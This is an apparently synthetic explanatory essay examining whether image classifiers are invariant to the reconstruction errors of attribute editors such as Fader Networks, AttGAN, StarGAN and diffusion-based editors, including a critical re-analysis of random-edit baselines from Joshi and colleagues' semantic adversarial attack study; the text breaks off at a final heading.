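# Are image classifiers invariant to the reconstruction errors of generative attribute editing?

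## How attribute editing changes an image, and what reconstruction error is

Attribute editing means changing one named property of a picture, such as hair colour or the presence of glasses on a face, while leaving everything else as it was. An attribute editor is a neural network that takes an image x and a list of attributes and returns an image with those attributes. It generates the whole output from an internal description of the input, rather than modifying the existing pixels. That description usually leaves out some information about the input.

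In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN, an editor from 2017, to add eyeglasses to a portrait. The glasses appeared, but the wrinkles and moles disappeared. Other editors also slightly change the background or lighting. Such errors occur even when no change is requested. If an editor G is given a face x and the attributes a that the face already has, its output G(x, a), called the reconstruction, still differs from x. The difference G(x, a) − x is the reconstruction error.

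Reconstruction error matters to anyone who tests an image classifier on edited pictures. If a gender classifier still gives the right answer after an editor adds glasses, the glasses and the reconstruction error together did not cause a mistake. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, inferred from such a test that their classifier was "generally invariant" to the reconstruction error. The question here is whether that inference holds for their classifier or for others.

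### What a classifier computes

An image classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted class, or label. The margin is that score minus the second-highest score. Suppose a network gives a face 4.1 for "female" and 1.3 for "male". It predicts "female" with a margin of 2.8. If an edited version of the face scores 2.9 and 2.6, the label stays the same but the margin shrinks to 0.3, a change that comparing only the labels would miss.

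An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier err. In the classic form, the attacker changes pixels too faintly for a person to notice, using the gradients of the classifier under attack (the target classifier), which measure how each score responds to each pixel. Joshi and colleagues instead searched over an editor's attribute values until the target classifier labeled the edited image differently from the original. The result is a semantic adversarial example, in which a person can easily see the change, such as a pair of glasses or an older-looking face, but would still give the original label. Every image in such a test has passed through the editor, so every image also has some reconstruction error.

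### Three encoder-decoder editors

Many attribute editors use an encoder to compress the image, layer by layer, into a code, and a decoder to turn that code and the list of attributes back into an image. These editors are hard to train because datasets rarely contain the same person in the same pose and light both with and without glasses, so there is no target image to compare an edit against. A reconstruction can be compared with the original image x. The three editors below handle the missing target differently, and they lose detail in different places.

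Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, used an encoder of seven layers, each of which halves the height and width of its input. A 256 × 256 image ends up as 512 small maps of 2 × 2, which makes 2,048 numbers in place of 196,608 colour values. Training on reconstruction alone does not produce an editor, because the code already records whether the face wears glasses and the decoder learns to ignore the attribute list. So a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the attributes from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes from which that prediction fails. Once the code carries no trace of the glasses, the decoder has to take that information from the list. The encoder and decoder together minimise

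squared reconstruction error − λ log P(wrong attributes | code),

where P is the discriminator's estimate and λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. A large λ strips more out of the code than the attribute and the images blur. With a small λ, changing the list has little effect. Detail therefore disappears twice, in the narrow code and in the pressure to remove attribute information from it. The loss is visible to people even at 64 × 64 resolution: raters judged 75 to 88% of merely reconstructed faces to be real photographs, against 87 to 93% of the untouched ones.

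In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) considered the constraint on the code excessive, because attributes are entangled with much else in a face and removing every trace of them also removes information the decoder needs. AttGAN constrains the output instead. An attribute classifier must detect the requested attributes in the edited image, and a discriminator must be unable to distinguish that image from a real one. A reconstruction loss, the absolute pixel difference between x and G(x, a), applies only when the requested attributes are the original ones, so it is never computed on an edited image. He and colleagues argue that the ability to preserve detail carries over from reconstruction to editing because the same network does both. When they removed the reconstruction loss, the attributes were still correct but the faces no longer looked like the same people.

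AttGAN loses detail mainly when its encoder shrinks the image. *STGAN* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2019) compared four versions of AttGAN with different numbers of skip connections, which carry the encoder's finer feature maps directly to the decoder. It scored reconstructions by PSNR, a measure of closeness in decibels (higher is closer; the formula comes below). The score was 22.7 with no skip connections, 24.1 with one, 26.1 with two and 29.7 with one at every level. However, edits failed noticeably more often with several connections. An editor that copies its input very well is less able to change it, and this trade-off recurs in nearly every later design.

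*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) shrinks the image only twice and receives the target attributes as extra channels alongside the pixels. It preserves content through cycle consistency. The network edits the image x to the new attributes a', then edits the result back to the original attributes a, and training penalises the difference between x and the final output, G(G(x, a'), a). This penalty does not directly constrain the first output, G(x, a').

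Gao and colleagues fed the smooth-skinned face with glasses back into StarGAN to remove the glasses, and nearly all the wrinkles and moles returned. The edited image must have contained this information in a form that viewers do not notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) had already described the effect in a related model, where a nearly imperceptible high-frequency signal carried the source image's details, and had compared the training procedure to training a generator of adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues also ran the editor with unchanged attributes. The hair and wrinkles in the output, G(x, a), differed markedly from those in the input, x, yet a second pass restored them almost perfectly. They found that forcing G(x, a) to equal x did not help, because the network then stopped editing.

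The reconstruction error of a cycle-consistent editor consists of lost detail and a faint, structured pattern that the network adds to the image.

### Later editors: inversion and diffusion

A second family of editors starts from a generator that already makes good images from random codes. The generator typically comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained against a discriminator that separates real images from generated ones. Editing a real photograph x first requires a code for it. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines inversion as the search for the code z that minimises a distance between the generated image and x. An encoder can estimate z quickly, step-by-step optimisation finds a closer match slowly, and hybrid methods do one after the other. *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a hybrid method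 with 500 optimisation steps, which take 30 to 45 seconds per image, and accepts the closest image found because an exact match usually cannot be found. The image generated from the unaltered code serves as G(x, a), and moving the code in a direction that represents age or smiling gives G(x, a'). *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (2021) treats the whole procedure as lossy compression that mostly loses background, make-up and illumination, which are specific to each photograph. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) reports the same trade-off for these editors: codes that reproduce a photograph more faithfully tend to be harder to edit.

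Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. SDEdit, an early editing method, adds noise to a photograph up to some level and then removes it under a new text description, so the model has to generate new detail wherever the noise hid the original. A later method, DDIM inversion, runs a deterministic version of the process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) traces the inaccuracy of DDIM inversion to a linear approximation whose errors propagate from step to step. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that these errors are amplified by guidance, the setting that makes the output follow the text more strongly. One remedy, null-text inversion, adjusts the model's representation of an empty prompt until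 the generation path stays close to the inversion path.

The editors in use in 2026 take a written instruction instead of a list of attributes. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, describes a move from GANs to diffusion models from 2022 onwards, and more recently to diffusion transformers and models that handle text and images together. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a transformer receives the instruction, an encoded copy of the source image, and a target that begins as pure noise. It updates the target step by step, with the source available throughout. These updates happen in the compressed space of an autoencoder, an encoder-decoder pair trained only to reproduce images. In Qwen-Image-Edit, according to *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026), that space has 16 channels at an eighth of the image's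 height and width, so 16 numbers replace the 192 colour values of each 8 × 8 block. This is a 12-fold reduction, compared with 96-fold in Fader Networks. Because the autoencoder's decoder produces the final image from this compressed form, we should expect some error even when the instruction is to change nothing. The error may also differ between runs, since the target starts from random noise.

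Commercial editors change quickly. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared two leading models in September, and by 4 November OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) had announced a successor to GPT-Image 2.5, with more precise editing over repeated rounds. Fader Networks, AttGAN and StarGAN are obsolete as tools, but they remain important here because Joshi and colleagues ran their experiments on the first two.

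### Separating the error from the edit

When an editor changes the attributes from a to a', the total change in the image splits into two parts:

G(x, a') − x = [G(x, a) − x] + [G(x, a') − G(x, a)]

The first bracket is the reconstruction error. The second is the edit effect, the part of the change that is due to the new attributes. The equation holds for any editor, since it only adds and subtracts G(x, a). Here it is on four invented pixels of a face, with brightness from 0 to 255, after a request for glasses:

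| | Cheek | Mole | Bridge of nose | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 180 | 90 | 170 | 60 |
| Reconstruction G(x, a) | 178 | 120 | 172 | 63 |
| Edited image G(x, a') | 177 | 121 | 40 | 63 |
| Reconstruction error | −2 | +30 | +2 | +3 |
| Edit effect | −1 | +1 | −132 | 0 |
| Total change | −3 | +31 | −130 | +3 |

The dark frame across the nose is almost entirely edit effect, and the fading of the mole is almost entirely reconstruction error. Comparing the original with the edited image gives only the bottom row. Recovering the two rows above it requires a separate run of the editor with the attributes unchanged.

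However, this split does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues saw AttGAN and StarGAN make blond hair blonder even when no attribute was changed, which is reconstruction error although it looks like an edit. The edit effect can also include changes nobody requested. He and colleagues describe an older model that turned men into women when asked to make their hair blond, because most blond people in its training data were women.

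*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) corrects for reconstruction error before editing. G(x, a) should equal x but in practice does not, so the method searches for a substitute input whose reconstruction is as close as possible to x, and edits that instead.

### How large is the error?

Four measures are common:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel differences.
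- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) for pixel values from 0 to 255.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares luminance, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares the responses of a pretrained neural network to the two images, as a stand-in for human judgement; lower means more alike.

Liu and colleagues measured reconstructions from five editors, including their own STGAN, on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. IcGAN is an early design that trains a generator and then fits an encoder to it. The last column converts the PSNR into a typical (root mean squared) error per pixel value.

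| Editor | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Typical error, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcGAN | 15.28 | 0.430 | about 44 |
| StarGAN | 22.80 | 0.819 | about 18 |
| AttGAN | 24.07 | 0.841 | about 16 |
| Fader Networks | 30.62 | 0.908 | about 8 |
| STGAN | 31.67 | 0.948 | about 7 |

Fader Networks do well partly because each of the models in this comparison handled a single attribute.

Whether such errors seem small depends on the measure. Lample and colleagues report an error of 0.0009 for their own reconstructions. They call this a root mean squared error, but it matches the 30.62 dB in the table only if it is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, the root mean squared error is the same 8 levels out of 255.

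An average also doesn't show where the error is. The four invented pixels have an MSE of 229 and a PSNR of 24.5 dB, close to AttGAN's score, and almost all of the error comes from the mole, which has nearly disappeared. Brightening each of the four pixels by 15 levels instead gives an MSE of 225 and nearly the same PSNR, but only makes the face a little lighter. A classifier that detects moles would treat the two faces very differently.

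The size of a reconstruction error in pixel values also does not determine whether a classifier will tolerate it. If no pixel changes by more than two levels, the PSNR is at least 42 dB and the image is far closer to the original than any reconstruction in the table. Adversarial perturbations about that small can still change a classifier's prediction.

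## What it means for a classifier to be invariant

A classifier is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. A claim of invariance means little unless it specifies which changes and which output. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard mathematical definition, under which a function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in a group. A group is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member and each has an inverse that undoes it, as with rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Reconstruction doesn't fit this definition, because an editor that has smoothed away a mole usually has no inverse step that brings it back. The paper lists changes without a known group among the cases its measures cannot handle.

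A definition of invariance that covers reconstruction needs a set of changed images instead of a group of transformations. Let C(x) be the set of changed versions of x that a test is about. If the test is about reconstruction error alone and the editor is deterministic, C(x) contains a single image, G(x, a). A diffusion editor that starts from random noise may return many different reconstructions of one photograph, in which case C(x) contains all of them. In a test of attribute edits, C(x) contains one image G(x, a') for every permitted setting a'.

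Invariance to one of these sets does not imply invariance to another. Suppose a classifier scores a woman's face 1.0 higher for "female" than for "male". Reconstruction lowers that difference by 1.5, which changes the label to "male". Adding lipstick then raises the difference by 2, which changes the label back to "female".

### Labels, scores and internal features

Write ŷ(x) for the predicted label, s(x) for the list of class scores, and h(x) for the features, meaning the activations of some layer inside the network. Any of them may stay the same while another changes. For each, a test can measure the average effect of a randomly drawn x' from C(x), or the effect of the worst x' in the set:

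| Output | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Label | share of pairs (x, x') with ŷ(x') ≠ ŷ(x) | share of images x for which some x' in C(x) has ŷ(x') ≠ ŷ(x) |
| Scores | mean of ‖s(x') − s(x)‖ | mean over x of the largest ‖s(x') − s(x)‖ in C(x) |
| Features | mean of ‖h(x') − h(x)‖ / M | mean over x of the largest ‖h(x') − h(x)‖ / M in C(x) |

Zero means perfect invariance in every cell. The constant M is the typical distance between the features of two different images. Kvinge and colleagues divide by such a constant because a distance of 5 is small in a layer where unrelated images lie 500 apart and large in one where they lie 6 apart. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes related measures for each layer or even each unit, which show where in a network the invariance arises.

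The average and worst-case rates of label change can differ widely. Suppose 100 faces have ten edits each, and for 40 of those faces exactly one edit changes the label. The average rate is 4%, because 40 of the 1,000 edits change the label, but the worst-case rate is 40%, because 40 of the 100 faces have an edit that does. Random edits estimate the average rate, while optimisation searches for the one edit in ten that changes the label. If C(x) contains only G(x, a), the two rates are the same.

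If two images produce identical features, the classifier gives them identical scores and therefore the same label. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network's output can also be invariant when its features are not. Checking for identical features is of limited use because it requires exact equality, and later layers can amplify a small difference in features into a large difference in scores.

A definition of invariance must also specify which scores should stay the same. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a network's raw scores from the probabilities it computes from them with the softmax function. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 4.1 and 1.3 give the same probabilities as 5.1 and 2.3. Invariance of the raw scores is therefore the stricter requirement.

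### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy compares predictions with the true labels. Label invariance compares the predictions on two versions of an image with each other, and the true label plays no part in it. Suppose a two-class model is 95% accurate on 1,000 original faces and again 95% accurate on their reconstructions. It makes 50 mistakes each time. If these are the same 50 faces, no label has changed. But they could also be 50 different faces:

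| | Correct after reconstruction | Wrong after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original | 900 | 50 |
| Wrong on the original | 50 | 0 |

Here 100 labels have changed, 10% of the total, but the accuracy is the same. In general, if the accuracy is A before and A' after, the share of changed labels lies between |A − A'| and (1 − A) + (1 − A'). If accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, between 2% and 12% of the labels could have changed. These bounds are fairly tight for a very good classifier, since at most 2% of the labels can have changed if accuracy is 99% before and after. If it is 70% before and after, up to 60% could have changed.

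The same distinction appears in earlier work on image compression. *Neural Image Decompression* (2018) used a pretrained object classifier to judge how well a network had restored heavily compressed pictures. It compared the classifier's output on each restored picture with its output on the original, and noted that this differs from checking the true class, because a restoration that corrects a wrong classification has still altered the image. It measured both the similarity of the 1,000 class scores and whether the original's top class was still among the restored picture's top one, five or ten. Joshi and colleagues instead counted correct labels on edited faces.

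### How a large margin hides a change in the scores

An image keeps its label whenever its scores move by less than the margin. So an unchanged label can mean that the scores hardly moved, or that they moved a lot but started far from the boundary. Suppose reconstruction reduces every face's margin by 6 in a two-class test. A face that starts with a margin of 12 keeps its label and one that starts with a margin of 3 does not, even though the classifier is equally sensitive in both cases.

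Probabilities can also conceal a change in the scores. If the margin in a two-class model falls from 12 to 6, the probability falls only from 99.999% to 99.75%, because the softmax function is almost flat, or saturated, near 100%. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might call the output stable. A test of score invariance should therefore use the raw scores.

Moskalev and colleagues measured how large the hidden change can be, using small networks that classified handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. One network had the invariance built in, because its first layer pooled over all four rotations. It reached 94.6% accuracy, and its scores did not change when a digit was rotated. A second, ordinary network was trained on rotated copies of the digits. It was nearly as accurate, at 94.0%, but its score error (half the average squared distance between the scores before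 and after rotation) was 98.6. Rotated copies of a single digit could land far apart in the last hidden layer while staying inside the region for the right class, because nothing in the training objective pushed them together.

The learned invariance also broke down quickly when Moskalev and colleagues blended the digits with pictures of clothing. If classifiers learn to tolerate reconstruction error in the same way, a face classifier may tolerate it on faces like those in its training set but not on others. This extrapolates from rotations of very small images, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "generally" in "generally invariant".

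*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence that scores contain much more information than is needed to choose the label. Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator to rebuild 64 × 64 photographs from only the raw scores of an object classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The rebuilt images generally had the right colours, textures and backgrounds, but often had the wrong left-right orientation, the wrong number of objects, or objects in slightly wrong places. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifier lost orientation and position because it was trained on flipped and shifted copies of photographs. If the scores record colour and background, an editor that alters the lighting or background will probably alter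 the scores, even if the label stays the same.

### Hard cases

A low invariance error is a good sign only if the classifier still responds to the things it should respond to. A classifier that answers "female" for every picture is perfectly invariant to reconstruction error, but it also ignores every other change, and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. Kvinge and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Under rotation, the output probabilities of networks with random, untrained weights were far more stable than those of trained networks, apparently because the untrained networks barely respond to their input. Their features, however, were less stable than those of the trained networks. Moskalev and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained a network with a penalty on score changes. Its score error fell from 98.6 to 0.02, but its accuracy fell to 87.9%,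 and it became less sensitive to every kind of change in the input, including changes unrelated to rotation.

A two-class gender classifier is a less extreme case. It could answer fairly well from a few cues, such as hair length and make-up. Wrinkles, moles, eye colour and the exact shape of the nose can change without affecting its answer. Joshi and colleagues tested this kind of classifier on faces. Its stability is weak evidence that an editor has preserved the face, because most of the face may be irrelevant to the answer.

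Feature invariance has direct practical consequences for a face verifier, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, typically by checking whether the distance between their features is below a threshold. The verifier must tolerate a new haircut, a beard or different lighting, but respond to bone structure. An editor that slightly narrows the jaw while rebuilding an image could leave every gender label unchanged and still push many faces over the verifier's threshold. AttGAN lost people's identity in a similar way without its reconstruction loss.

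In the last case, invariance is undesirable. A detector of generated images uses the traces left by a generative model to separate generated images from real ones, so it fails if it gives a photograph and its reconstruction the same label. An object classifier should give both the same label, even though it may have the same architecture as the detector and start from the same weights.

### Networks can learn to detect generated and reconstructed images

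Detection studies give strong evidence that neural networks can pick up reconstruction errors, so when reconstruction leaves a label unchanged, it is unlikely to be because the error is too faint for a network to detect.

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, asked how much of an image one has to destroy before a classifier can no longer tell real from generated. They took 70,000 real faces at 256 × 256 pixels and 70,000 faces from each of three generators: StyleGAN2, which is a GAN; VD VAE, a deep autoencoder; and a latent diffusion model. Then they degraded the real and generated images in the same way, trained new classifiers from scratch on 80% of them, and tested on the rest. Guessing gives 50%. The best classifier for each version reached these accuracies:

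| Version of the face | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Edges only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of face regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

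Accuracy from a crop of the nose alone was at least 99.9% for all three generators. On photographs of everyday objects, accuracy was still between 90% and 96% after heavy JPEG compression (quality 25). Rafi and colleagues explain that an accuracy well above 50% proves that the two sets of images differ, but an accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that they are the same, because a different classifier might still tell them apart.

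These faces, however, are generated rather than reconstructed. A generator has to produce the position of the eyes from scratch, whereas a reconstruction mostly keeps it from the photograph, so the landmark result in particular may not carry over. A side experiment by Rafi and colleagues is closer to the question here. They altered real handwritten digits almost invisibly, for example with a very slight blur or faint noise, and trained a network to separate altered from unaltered digits, which it did correctly more than 90% of the time.

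In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate real photographs from their reconstructions. They made the reconstructions by passing 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without editing or denoising. For the classifier, they used a ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify ImageNet objects, and retrained all of it. On new images, it correctly labelled 99.93% of real photographs and 99.31% of Stable Diffusion images. A third of those Stable Diffusion images came from InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-based editor, and another third were inversions of real faces. After random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes, accuracy on the Stable Diffusion images dropped to 86.5%.

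The content of the training pictures mattered little. When Rajan and colleagues repeated the training with abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, the detector still caught 99.75% of the Stable Diffusion images, though it also mistook about 15% of real photographs for generated ones. It had learned the trace of the autoencoder, which is specific to the type of autoencoder. The original detector caught under 10% of images from FLUX, whose compressed space has 16 channels instead of four. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reproduced the method, found no visible difference in content between photographs and copies, and reported that such detectors generalise poorly.

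Part of the trace comes from fine detail. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPEG compression has often removed the finest detail from photographs, and that an autoencoder puts fine detail back. A detector that relies on these high frequencies caught 93% of visually identical reconstructions, but far fewer once Chen and colleagues had masked the highest frequencies. They then built a harder test in which each reconstruction took its highest frequencies from the original photograph. The frequency-based detector caught only 0.5% of these, but the one by Rajan and colleagues still caught 86.6%, so some other difference must remain.

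Some detectors of generated images miss it. In the same test, a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, caught only 3.6% of the copies. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the final features of several large pretrained networks. The best classifier used DINOv3, a network trained on unlabeled images, and was about 96% accurate on fully generated images. Yet Zhou and colleagues describe these features as "blind to pure VAE reconstruction", in which a photograph is only passed through an autoencoder.

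Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, traced this insensitivity to the detectors' training data and the layers they read. Pandey kept DINOv3 fixed, copied 1,000 real photographs with an autoencoder, and gave the copies to several small detectors that read DINOv3's features. All of the detectors flagged 4 to 5% of the untouched originals. Those trained on generated images flagged 15 to 25% of the copies. A detector trained on copies flagged 50.1% when it read the final layer and 97.6% when it read middle layers. So DINOv3's features contained the information, mostly in the middle layers, and whether a detector used it depended on its training.

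Pandey's training set also contained photographs labelled "real" that had been blurred until they were as far from the original as the copies were, so blur does not explain the result. But the 97.6% was measured on copies made by the same autoencoder as in training. One resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the trained detectors' performance on generated images by 19 to 27 percentage points. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) shows that imperceptible adversarial changes can also make generated images pass as real.

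The layer-by-layer result suggests that a target classifier's middle layers may contain the reconstruction error and its later layers may discard most of it before the classifier outputs a label. CLIP showed the same decline towards its final layer. But Pandey did not test a network trained with class labels, and Rajan and colleagues retrained every layer of the one they started from. Neither study measured how much of the error the features of an ordinary gender or object classifier contain.

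## What the experiments with random and unoptimised edits showed

Joshi and colleagues tried random edits only as a baseline for their optimised ones, and their remark that the classifier is "generally invariant" refers to that baseline. They were not studying reconstruction error, so they did not take some of the measurements needed to support the remark, but their results still allow a fairly detailed check of it.

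### The set-up

The gender classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, the last of which gave one score for each gender. Joshi and colleagues trained it on 70% of CelebA, adding mirrored copies of the photographs, and drew 500 faces at random from the 10% they had set aside for testing. They trained a second classifier of the same design to sort faces into two age groups.

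They edited the faces with four kinds of editor:

- Single-attribute Fader Networks, which Lample and colleagues had published, each changed one property, such as eyeglasses or the shape of the nose.
- Multi-attribute Fader Networks changed three properties in one pass. Joshi and colleagues trained three of these themselves and found it difficult, because facial attributes are hard to separate from one another.
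- Cascades ran three single-attribute Fader Networks in sequence, so that each one edited the output of the one before.
- A pretrained AttGAN with 13 attributes changed five or six of them.

In a Fader Network, 0 means an attribute is absent and 1 means it is present. Joshi and colleagues allowed values from −3 to 3, so most of the permitted settings exaggerate the attribute or its absence. For AttGAN, they allowed values from −1 to 1.

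Joshi and colleagues adapted their random baseline to attributes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which studied rotated and shifted pictures. For each face, they drew ten random attribute settings and kept the edited image with the highest cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier gives the true class a lower probability. They then checked whether the classifier labelled that image correctly.

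With two classes, the classifier is right whenever it gives the true class more than 50%. So if any of the ten edits causes a mistake, the edit with the highest loss does too, and the result is the worst-of-10 accuracy, or the share of faces that the classifier labels correctly under all ten edits. With more classes, choosing the edit with the highest loss can miss a mistake. For example, the classifier might give the true class 40% and two rivals 30% each under one edit, but give the true class 45% and a single rival 55% under another. The first edit has the higher loss, even though the classifier labels it correctly and gets the second wrong.

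These are the worst-of-10 accuracies. In rows labelled "age/gender", the gender classifier was tested on age edits and the age classifier on gender edits.

| Editor | Attributes edited | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fader Network, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 89% | 87% |
| | Age/gender | 96% | 93% |
| | Nose shape | 90% | 88% |
| One Fader Network, three attributes | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 89% | 86% |
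| | Age/gender, chubbiness, pale skin | 81% | 85% |
| | Eyeglasses, age/gender, smile | 87% | 84% |
| Three Fader Networks in sequence | Eyeglasses, age/gender, nose shape | 55.6% | 68% |
| | Age/gender, nose shape, eye shape | 93% | 68% |
| | Eyeglasses, nose shape, eye shape | not tested | 80% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 32.8% | not tested |
| | The same five and eyebrows | 40.4% | not tested |

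With 500 faces, the sampling error is about 3 points either way at 89% and about 4 points at 32.8%, which is small compared with the differences between editors. For 336 of the 500 faces, at least one of ten five-attribute AttGAN edits fooled the gender classifier.

### From ten random edits to one

A worst-of-10 accuracy of 89% does not mean that the classifier gets 89% of random edits right. For a face x, let p(x) be the probability that it correctly labels a single random edit. If the ten draws are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p(x)¹⁰. Averaging over faces gives two quantities:

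S = mean of p(x), the accuracy on a single random edit

A = mean of p(x)¹⁰, the worst-of-10 accuracy

A probability raised to the tenth power can't exceed the probability itself, so A is at most S. The upper limit on S comes from Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends upwards, such as p¹⁰, the average height of the curve is at least its height at the average p. So S¹⁰ is at most A, and therefore

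A ≤ S ≤ A^(1/10).

For the eyeglasses edits, A is 0.89 and its tenth root is 0.988, so the classifier labels between 89% and 98.8% of single random edits correctly. The lower figure applies if it mislabels 11% of the faces under every edit and never mislabels the rest, and the upper figure applies if every edit of every face has the same 1.2% chance of causing a mistake. The range is much wider when A is low. It is 55.6% to 94.3% for the cascade that scored 55.6%, and 32.8% to 89.5% for the five-attribute AttGAN edits.

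Joshi and colleagues do not describe how they drew their random settings. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), which uses the same kind of test, specifies that the draws are uniform and independent. The missing detail makes little difference to the results. A face counts as a failure if the classifier gets at least one of its ten edits wrong, so the share of all drawn edits that the classifier got right is at most 100% minus a tenth of the failure rate, however the edits were drawn. This gives 98.9% instead of 98.8% for eyeglasses and 93.3% instead of 89.5% for AttGAN.

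Engstrom and colleagues measured both quantities on the same classifiers, which shows where in the range real values can fall. They used pictures from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories. They rotated the pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height.

| Data | Worst-of-10 accuracy | Implied range for one random change | Measured for one random change |
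|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.3% | 73.3 to 96.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 20.1 to 85.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | 47.8% | 47.8 to 92.9% | 63.4% |

All three measurements lie inside the range, but MNIST is close to the top and ImageNet is about a third of the way up, so there is no fixed conversion. A likely reason for the low ImageNet value is that the classifier already misclassified 24% of the photographs before any rotation, and a random rotation rarely corrects such a mistake. If attribute edits behaved somewhat like these rotations, the single-edit accuracy for five-attribute AttGAN edits would be roughly 52 to 83%.

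### The argument and its premises

Joshi and colleagues describe the randomly edited images as "mostly classified correctly" and the editors' reconstruction error as "low". Their reasoning has this form:

Premise 1: The classifier labels most randomly edited images correctly.

Premise 2: Every edited image contains reconstruction error.

Conclusion: The classifier is generally invariant to reconstruction error.

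Premise 1 is true of the Fader Networks. Even the worst cascade left more than half of the faces correctly labelled under all ten edits. For AttGAN, the figures behind the premise, 32.8% and 40.4%, contradict it. The premise may still be true of single AttGAN edits, since the derivation above allows up to 89.5%, but Joshi and colleagues do not report the single-edit figure. With five attributes, the random edits fooled the classifier more often than the optimised ones. This looks like a misprint but need not be one, because Engstrom and colleagues also found that ten random draws did more damage than a gradient-based search.

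The AttGAN figures do not prove that reconstruction error changes the classifier's output, however, because both sets of attributes include a moustache. If an editor puts a moustache on a woman's face and a gender classifier then labels the face "male", the moustache is the most likely cause. Age and hair colour may also be cues to gender in a collection of celebrity photographs. Reconstruction error could have contributed, since Liu and colleagues found AttGAN's typical error to be about twice that of single-attribute Fader Networks, but Joshi and colleagues considered AttGAN's reconstructions "more stable". The AttGAN results therefore neither support nor refute the conclusion for that editor.

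It is also unclear how much harm the random edits did, because Joshi and colleagues give two figures for the gender classifier's accuracy on unedited faces, 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the supplement. The difference matters most for the edits of age, after which the classifier still scored 96%. If the clean accuracy was 99.7%, the worst of ten age edits lowered it by 3.7 percentage points, and by the bounds in the previous section between 3.7% and 4.3% of the labels changed. If it was 95.6%, the edits did not lower accuracy, and between 0.4% and 8.4% of the labels changed. A worst-of-10 accuracy slightly above the clean accuracy is possible, because the unedited photograph is not among the ten images and because 480 correct faces out of 500 is within sampling error of the expected 478. The eyeglasses edits lowered accuracy by either 10.7 or 6.6 points. Joshi and colleagues report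 no clean accuracy for the age classifier, so its losses are unknown.

Premise 2 holds for all of these editors. But Joshi and colleagues did not measure the reconstruction error, so their results do not show that it is "low". They do report one distance between images, which is the largest change in any pixel value over their optimised multi-attribute edits. It is 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 222 of 255 levels. But this distance includes the edit effect, and a single pixel under a new pair of glasses could account for it.

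### Does the conclusion follow?

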